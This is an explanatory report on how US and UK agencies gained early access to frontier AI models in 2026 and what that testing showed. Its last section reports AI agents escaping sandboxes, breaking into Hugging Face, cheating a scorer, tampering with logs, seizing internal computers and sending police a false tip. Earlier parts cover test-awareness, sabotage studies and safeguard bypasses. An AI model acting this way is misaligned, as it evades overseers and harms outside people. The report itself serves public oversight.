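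Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models. The American one, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that CAISI was expected to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development, but it kept testing models. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

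Under these agreements, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies can participate, and testing can take place on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not specify how many evaluations took place before release, how early a developer must provide a model, or whether the agreements cover models that only the developer's own staff will use.

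The five companies do not include Meta, Amazon or any Chinese developer. CAISI can still test a Chinese model once its weights are public, and it has published an evaluation of DeepSeek.

The British government signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. The access can still be broad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has separate sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's hacking ability, its safeguards, its behaviour and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. None of the card's section headings mentions CAISI, though CAISI may have tested the model and reported only to the company and other agencies.

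### Who had Claude Mythos Preview, and when

Claude Mythos Preview turned early access from a matter for specialists into White House policy. Anthropic saw worrying early signs during training, so it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use the model widely on February 24, 2026.

Some officials had the model by the time Anthropic announced it on April 7. The system card, published with the announcement, lists government organisations among the outside groups that tested the model for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but its description of the testing does not name them or say when they got access. Other officials had only been told about the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* says that before the announcement, Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department, senior federal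 officials and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations but named only 12. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had moved to cut Anthropic off in February and was arguing in court that using the company's tools threatened national security. The dispute between the department and Anthropic was over the company's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. British intelligence agencies said they had access through UK AISI.

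The NSA got its access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected cyber defenders, according to a US official's account relayed by GovCon Wire. The agency therefore seems to have had the model as one of Anthropic's partners. The official said the model was used in authorised attacks on internal networks to find their weaknesses. CAISI's job, by contrast, is to measure what a model can do and tell the rest of the government.

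Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported in mid-June that CISA had received full access to the model about a week earlier, roughly 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director had still not given CISA clear rules for using the model. By then Anthropic had released a successor.

### The order of June 2

In early May, reports said the White House was considering an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, possibly including government clearance for new models. President Trump then withdrew one version over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed a revised version on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis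 by the lobbying firm BGR, says the revision cut the government's preview from 90 days to 30 but was otherwise substantially the same as earlier drafts.

The order, as published by the White House, gave several agencies 60 days to build two things. The first was a classified set of benchmarks for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

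The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

Only cyber capability counts towards the designation, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing biological viruses or automating AI research, but ordinary at hacking, would not be covered. A developer cannot tell whether its model qualifies without asking the government, because the benchmarks are classified. If the developer doesn't ask, the order provides no way for officials to learn of the model.

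Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be taking part. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes the access as coming before public release, but the order's text counts back from release to partners. The order's version is better for the government because Anthropic never planned to put Mythos Preview on general sale, so a period counted back from public release would never have begun.

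The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. WilmerHale concludes that the government gets no veto and that developers still decide when to release their models.

The order does not name CAISI, which had done the most testing under the earlier agreements. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and the Commerce Department is only consulted. WilmerHale advised companies with CAISI agreements to find out how the new framework would interact with those agreements and whether it might replace them. CISA became one of the three lead agencies about a week before it had full access to the model that had prompted much of the concern.

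### The export-control letter

The bar on licensing applies only to the government's powers under that section of the order, and the Commerce Department soon used a different power. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. On June 12, the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence. The letter covered giving the models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

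Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the government issued the directive after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to MeriTalk, the government let some organisations have Mythos 5 back on June 27 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

According to SecurityBrief, Anthropic also offered the government expanded early access to models and safeguards for designated agencies, faster warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. OpenAI came under pressure too. According to DW, it was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

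Two people told CNBC that by July the government was also approving the companies' lists of partners for Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary. That may accurately describe the June order, but a company that has just lost its best product for 19 days has a strong reason to take part.

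### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff from the leading companies reviewed the framework at the White House on August 4.

The public has not seen the framework, and a coalition has written a letter asking for it to be published. Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process remained confidential.

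There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold and an adversary could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The case for keeping the basic rules secret is weaker. An attacker would gain little from knowing how long officials get a model, which companies take part and what happens if a test goes badly. Without those facts, Congress and allied governments cannot tell whether a particular release was reviewed.

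Three unnamed people told Politico that the framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The argument for exempting them is that they are less capable than the top American models, so reviewing them would take testers' time for smaller risks. But a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. If an open model reached the threshold, early review would matter more for it than for a model its developer could switch off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

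Some lawmakers wanted to make review mandatory, but opponents blocked their bill on September 29, so developers can still decline to take part.

### The request to test before Britain

In September the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico broke the story on September 24, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports what each side said. A senior US official said the request was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

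A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released the model only to a group of US organisations. It said it was working with the US government to add more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

The claim that this was existing policy is hard to check. UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by the day of their release in June, and British agencies had Mythos Preview in April. American testers may have tested each model first, but neither government has published the dates needed to confirm this.

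Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the Opus 5.5 launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. British testers could presumably still use the public versions, as any customer can, but they would have lost the chance to test before launch or to try versions with fewer safeguards. They had no version of Mythos 5.1 to test.

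On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. A Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. The reports do not say whether UK AISI then received Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain and said the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

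Britain has one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world, but it lost early access to two companies' models for at least 17 days because the companies agreed to a non-binding request from another government. Britain had no legal right to the models. The US government has more influence over American companies, but its testing agreements are also voluntary.

### How early is early access?

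Few developers publish all the dates needed to measure how long they use a model internally before a government agency receives it. The table shows what is known for three sets of releases in 2026.

| Model | First internal use | Government access | Release to partners | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | Some government testers by April 7 (day 42 at the latest); NSA by April 19 (day 54); CISA in about the second week of June (around day 105) | April 7 (day 42) | None planned |
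| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before June 9; exact date unclear | UK AISI by June 9; start date unclear | June 9 (Mythos 5) | June 9 (Fable 5) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September 22 |

The figures for Mythos Preview are upper limits, except for CISA's. The NSA may have had the model well before Axios learned of it, and the government testers mentioned in the system card must have started before April 7, because the card includes their results.

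On the day Fable 5 was released, Xander Davies of UK AISI posted that his team had bypassed some of its safeguards within hours and then spent two more days on dedicated testing (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The team therefore had the model for at least about two days before release, and possibly much longer. The system card includes examples of Anthropic's staff using Mythos 5 in their work, but its summary does not give the date they started.

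If the June order had existed in February, a full 30-day window before Mythos Preview's release to partners on April 7 would have begun on March 8. Officials would have received the model 12 days after Anthropic's staff did, and probably sooner than most of them actually got it. A 90-day window before the same release would have begun on January 7, 48 days before staff had even an early version, so Anthropic would have had to give officials a model that was still in training or delay its release to partners.

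The 30-day window works less well when a company uses a model internally for longer before sharing it with partners. If OpenAI had first shared GPT-4 with partners at launch, officials given the full 30 days would have received it about five months into its six months of internal use. The 30-day period never starts if a developer doesn't share the model with partners.

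## What government testers can learn from the models they get

Testers who get a model weeks before release may still learn little about it if they can only type questions and read the answers. How much they learn depends largely on what else the developer lets them see and change.

### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets testers train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). With white-box access, testers can inspect and alter everything inside the model. A developer can give testers deep access to a model while sharing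 little about how it trained and tested that model, or the reverse.

The table combines both kinds of access, in rough order of depth.

| What testers get | What they can learn | What CAISI and UK AISI are known to get |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do | Both have it, like anyone else |
| Version with fewer or no safeguards | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse | Both |
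| Visible reasoning | Why the model failed or refused, and whether it suspected a test | UK AISI, for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Whether extra training brings out abilities that prompts miss | Open-weight models only |
| Model weights | What happens inside the model, including possible signs of lying | Open-weight models only |
| Training data and company records | What the model has learned, what the company's own tests found and how staff use it | Documents about safeguards |
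| Interviews with staff | How people use the model and what worries them about it | Technical meetings about safeguards |

A version of the model without safeguards is probably the most useful thing testers can get in addition to the public interface. A public model may fail to answer a question about a pathogen because it lacks the knowledge or because its safety training makes it refuse, and an outsider often cannot tell which. Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem, helps testers tell the two apart. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that no prompt happens to bring out. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which white-box attacks uncovered dangerous capabilities that ordinary questioning had missed. Deeper access also increases the damage if a tester leaks something or a spy breaks in.

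The last two rows concern the company more than the model. An official who had the weights could find out what the model can be made to do, but would need to see records or talk to people to find out how the company uses it.

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described what they had given the two institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists model versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, prototypes of new safeguards, internal documents on their design and known weaknesses, and scores from its classifiers, separate programs that screen for harmful content. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for UK AISI, including the reasoning of the models that monitor for biological misuse. Neither company mentions fine-tuning, weights or training data.

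The institutes therefore had black-box access to the models and somewhat deeper access to the safeguards. Most outside evaluations also rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The depth of access varies by company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a study of four models, Souly, Kirk and colleagues could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Developers may since have given deeper access, especially for classified tests, without announcing it.

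American officials can examine some Chinese models more deeply than the best American ones, because those Chinese models are open-weight and anyone can download and fine-tune them.

### Flaws that companies fixed

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought other protections would prevent attackers from using them.

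The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

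UK AISI worked for longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Between May and August 2025, its testers met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed its safeguards, and the testers attacked them again. By the end, an attack that worked across the whole system required sophisticated techniques. Developing it also set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing it.

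Anthropic gives similar examples. Government testers could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content. A more elaborate attack led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability.

These examples show what testing can achieve, but the companies chose which ones to publish. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Some companies may have fixed problems without saying so, but testers can find out only by repeating the test on the new version, which again requires the company's cooperation.

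### How well models can hack

The first joint American and British tests, in late 2024, measured the abilities of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development. Models at that time were weak at hacking. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

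The institute used two kinds of test on Mythos Preview. One was "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

These challenges test separate skills, so the institute also built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where an attacker must combine many steps. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial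 part, so the institute learned little about its ability to attack such equipment.

These results came as the institute was repeatedly revising its forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The revision raised the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

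AISI published the newest result on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

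GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 of computing. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a customer could do the same. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

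CAISI's 2026 publications include three assessments of Chinese models. In April, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study also from July, includes a test of how often models can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack.

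CAISI then stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI may know a great deal about the latest American models, but members of Congress and state officials can no longer learn about them from its published research.

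### Why a result can mislead

Testers learn much more about a model's abilities from a success than from a failure. If a model takes over a simulated network without help, it can clearly do so under those conditions. If it fails, the testers may have run out of time, given it poor tools or received the wrong version, or the model may not have tried.

Government testers often have little time. UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, although the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that with three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new tests or rerun those that failed. UK AISI avoided some of these limits in its work with OpenAI, which continued through two product launches. But when testing before release takes longer, the developer may change the model significantly before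 the testers finish.

Testers also need a good scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and lets it work through a long task. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged. A government that used one standard scaffold for every model could therefore underestimate some of them. The developer's engineers may have spent months building a better scaffold for their own model.

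How capable a model appears in testing also depends on how much computing power it is given. UK AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at a cyber range, and its results at different token budgets showed that performance was still improving at that limit. A developer that used ten times as many tokens would probably see a stronger performance than the testers did.

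Cyber ranges can also overstate a model's abilities. Neither The Last Ones nor Cooling Tower had human defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and it planned ranges with active monitoring and incident response.

More realistic tests are also more dangerous. UK AISI had given models live internet access because real attackers have it, but some models acted outside the test. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in August and resumed most of its work around October 1 with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The new controls were necessary, but they may make some tests less like a real attack.

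### Models that recognise a test

A model's ability to recognize tests is a bigger problem when officials want to know how it will behave than when they want to know what it can do. A model that takes over a network during a test has shown that it can, but a model that behaves well could be doing so only because it detected signs of a test.

At UK AISI, Souly and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research if they worked as research assistants inside a frontier lab. In a typical scenario, the model had to help make another AI system less inclined to preserve itself, and could quietly do the job badly. A second AI model played the human user and simulated the results of any tools the tested model used. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, although Sonnet 4.5 and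 the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help.

The team imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to make the scenarios convincing. They then compared simulated sessions with real sessions from their own office and asked the models which were tests. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, largely because the work was so sensitive.

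Without being asked, some models also raised the possibility that they were being tested. With reasoning on, the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. With reasoning off, the figures were 12.7% and 26.5%. GPT-5's rate was zero, but this means very little because the testers could not read its reasoning.

Souly and colleagues have a partial answer to the problem. If sensitive work makes a model suspicious in a test, the same work would probably make it suspicious in real use, so the test may still predict its behaviour. But they accept that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. They also expect more capable models to recognise such tests more easily.

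Later evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. The company used interpretability tools, which analyse what happens inside a model, to review transcripts of its own behavioural tests. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% is not comparable with UK AISI's figures, which are based only on what models wrote. Government testers would need access to the model's internals to make the same measurement.

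### The wrong version, or the wrong danger

UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview were out of date within about a month. In May 2026 the institute tested a checkpoint saved later in the model's development. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That rise could be luck, given so few attempts, but the new version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

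OpenAI (2026) stresses that tests of versions with reduced safeguards measure underlying capability and do not show how public products ordinarily behave. These versions may be the better guide for officials interested in internal use, but testers rarely get the private code and extra computing power that may come with the version staff use. UK AISI has responded by testing new versions as it gets them, which helps only when the developer provides them.

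Government testing also concentrates on a few dangers. OpenAI describes CAISI's evaluations as covering cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and other national security matters. The June executive order considers only cyber capability. This focus is reasonable because governments have expertise and secret information in these areas that companies lack. But officials may learn little about how well a model does AI research. UK AISI's sabotage study is an exception, and its researchers plan to cover other kinds of sabotage and more areas of research.

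### Who is using the model, and for what

None of this testing shows what the developer's own staff are doing with the model. Zero Energy gave British officials strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a fairly secure network, but it didn't show them how many OpenAI employees could use the model without its cyber safeguards or whether anyone had connected it to the company's training systems.

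Even UK AISI's sabotage study, which was about work inside a lab, did not observe that work directly. The researchers imitated Anthropic's internal assistant by inspecting the requests that Claude Code sends to the company's servers, and they invented the research tasks. They learned how the models behaved in a plausible version of the job, but not whether Anthropic gives its models that job or how closely people check the results.

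Companies that describe internal use often do so at launch. On November 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that during pre-release testing, the models had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and had designed three working electronic devices. A government tester with access to the same models in October could have measured how well they wrote code, but would have had to ask Anthropic what its engineers were using them for.

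Testers may never get a model that a company plans to keep internal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that assessors working inside the company could help scrutinise such models. At least some companies already collect information on what their models do. OpenAI monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does during a task, including its reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before internal use. An official with the monitoring logs could see what the model had been doing on a given day, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI has announced that it receives them.

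## How governments learned of the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly did things that nobody had told them to do, including breaking into another company and applying for American visas. Most of this happened during internal tests, which governments know the least about. The incidents test how well the reporting channels work in practice, and it is still unclear when a government first learned of most of them.

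| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models act outside their test environments (three cases) | Earliest in April | After July 23 | Unknown | Late July |
| Anthropic model submits visa applications | May and August | Unknown | By about October 9 | About October 9 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, after warning signs from late May | Unknown; a White House adviser knew by July 23 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
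| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | Early October | October 9 |
| OpenAI agents take control of some of OpenAI's research computers | July 19 | July 19 | Unknown | August 26 (details) |
| OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses work | Unknown; pause from September 20 to October 1 | Unknown | Unknown | By November |

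### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find material that would help them cheat on the test. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that only a few of its staff used and that it never intended to release, so officials could not have learned about the model from a system card or any other launch document.

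Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. On July 16 it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which blamed an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day only as a customer, to find out whether its data was safe. OpenAI found the connection on July 20 while investigating a different alert, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on July 21.

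OpenAI disclosed the problem only a day after discovering it, but could have discovered it much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using internet access they were not supposed to have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline, made some fixes and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

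Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

A reporting deadline would probably not have helped much, since it runs from when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one. If the break-in had been reportable under all three sets of rules and the reporting period had started on July 20, a report would have been due by July 23 in New York, July 25 under the EU's Code of Practice and August 4 in California. OpenAI made its public announcement before all three dates. For most of the eight weeks between the first warning signs and the announcement, the company did not understand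 what its agents were doing.

It is hard to establish what OpenAI told the US government. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing. The official did not say when Kratsios received it or whether it came from OpenAI. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED gives no dates.

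OpenAI's written accounts are less specific. The company's description of its response mentions Hugging Face, outside lawyers, a security firm and two research organisations, but no government agency. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI about this, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that the company's reply did not name any agency it had informed.

OpenAI was much quicker to notify the maker of the software its agents had taken over. It found the problem on July 5 and reported the flaw on July 6. Software companies have long had customs for reporting flaws to each other, but no equally settled custom exists for telling a government that AI agents have found and exploited a flaw.

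Other officials had to ask for information. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing on July 31. On August 4, two weeks after the announcement, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its documents and wrote that the company might have broken the law, based on "facts already in the public record".

The best independent account came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI had asked to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating,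 and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local.

The attempt to tamper with logs matters for every kind of incident report, because companies reconstruct incidents largely from their logs. If the agents were able to change those logs, a company can report honestly and still be wrong.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Mission Local reports that the investigators could look only at June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Officials therefore have good independent evidence about what the agents did, but only OpenAI's own account of what the company knew and when.

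### OpenAI's own computers, and the September pause

An alert about a different incident led OpenAI to the Hugging Face connection. On July 19, agents in another set of tests gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research computing. They read stored passwords and keys, including some for the company's security monitoring, and may have exposed a few internal systems to the internet. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began shutting down the tests at 17:37. The agents did much of the most serious damage to OpenAI's controls during those five and a half hours.

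Some of these agents ran on an internal model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI had classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity by late August. OpenAI stresses that the two models had different post-training.

An official worried about losing control of AI might reasonably care more about this incident than about the Hugging Face incident, because the agents were gaining power over the systems meant to contain them. But it had no outside victim who could announce it. The public learned the details on August 26, more than five weeks later, from a technical report mainly about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said it had included them to give a more complete account. If the agents had never attacked another company, OpenAI might not have published such a report.

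Even less is public about the incident in September. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. It is unclear when the model gained that access, when staff noticed and whether any government knew about the pause at the time.

OpenAI had already paused some internal work on Astra in August until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Such a pause is useful for officials to know about because it delays the company's work and costs it money, which suggests real concern. But neither the state laws nor the EU's Code requires a company to report the pause itself. Even if the September incident had been reportable in California and OpenAI had discovered it on the day the September pause began, the report would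 not have been due until October 5, four days after work resumed.

### Anthropic's two rounds of disclosure

Anthropic began searching its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had acted outside their test environments. Casar (2026) writes in a letter to the company's chief executive that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. He saw nothing in the company's reply to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In one incident, the model Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

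Casar had asked Anthropic whether it had told any government about such events, and how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment. He says Anthropic answered neither question, and that OpenAI did not answer a similar question about the number of incidents. The table may therefore include most of the incidents that happened or only a small part of them.

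In July, one company's public statement did more to uncover incidents than any legal duty. It prompted Anthropic's search, and Meta also disclosed a breakout within days, as The Next Web notes. This works only if one company chooses to publish first and others then search their own records and report what they find.

Anthropic published a second set of incidents on October 9. In the best known incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it came to a page about an unsolved murder and used the police tip form there to report that it might have seen someone matching the suspect's description near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log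 in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

The Philadelphia police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (quoted in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

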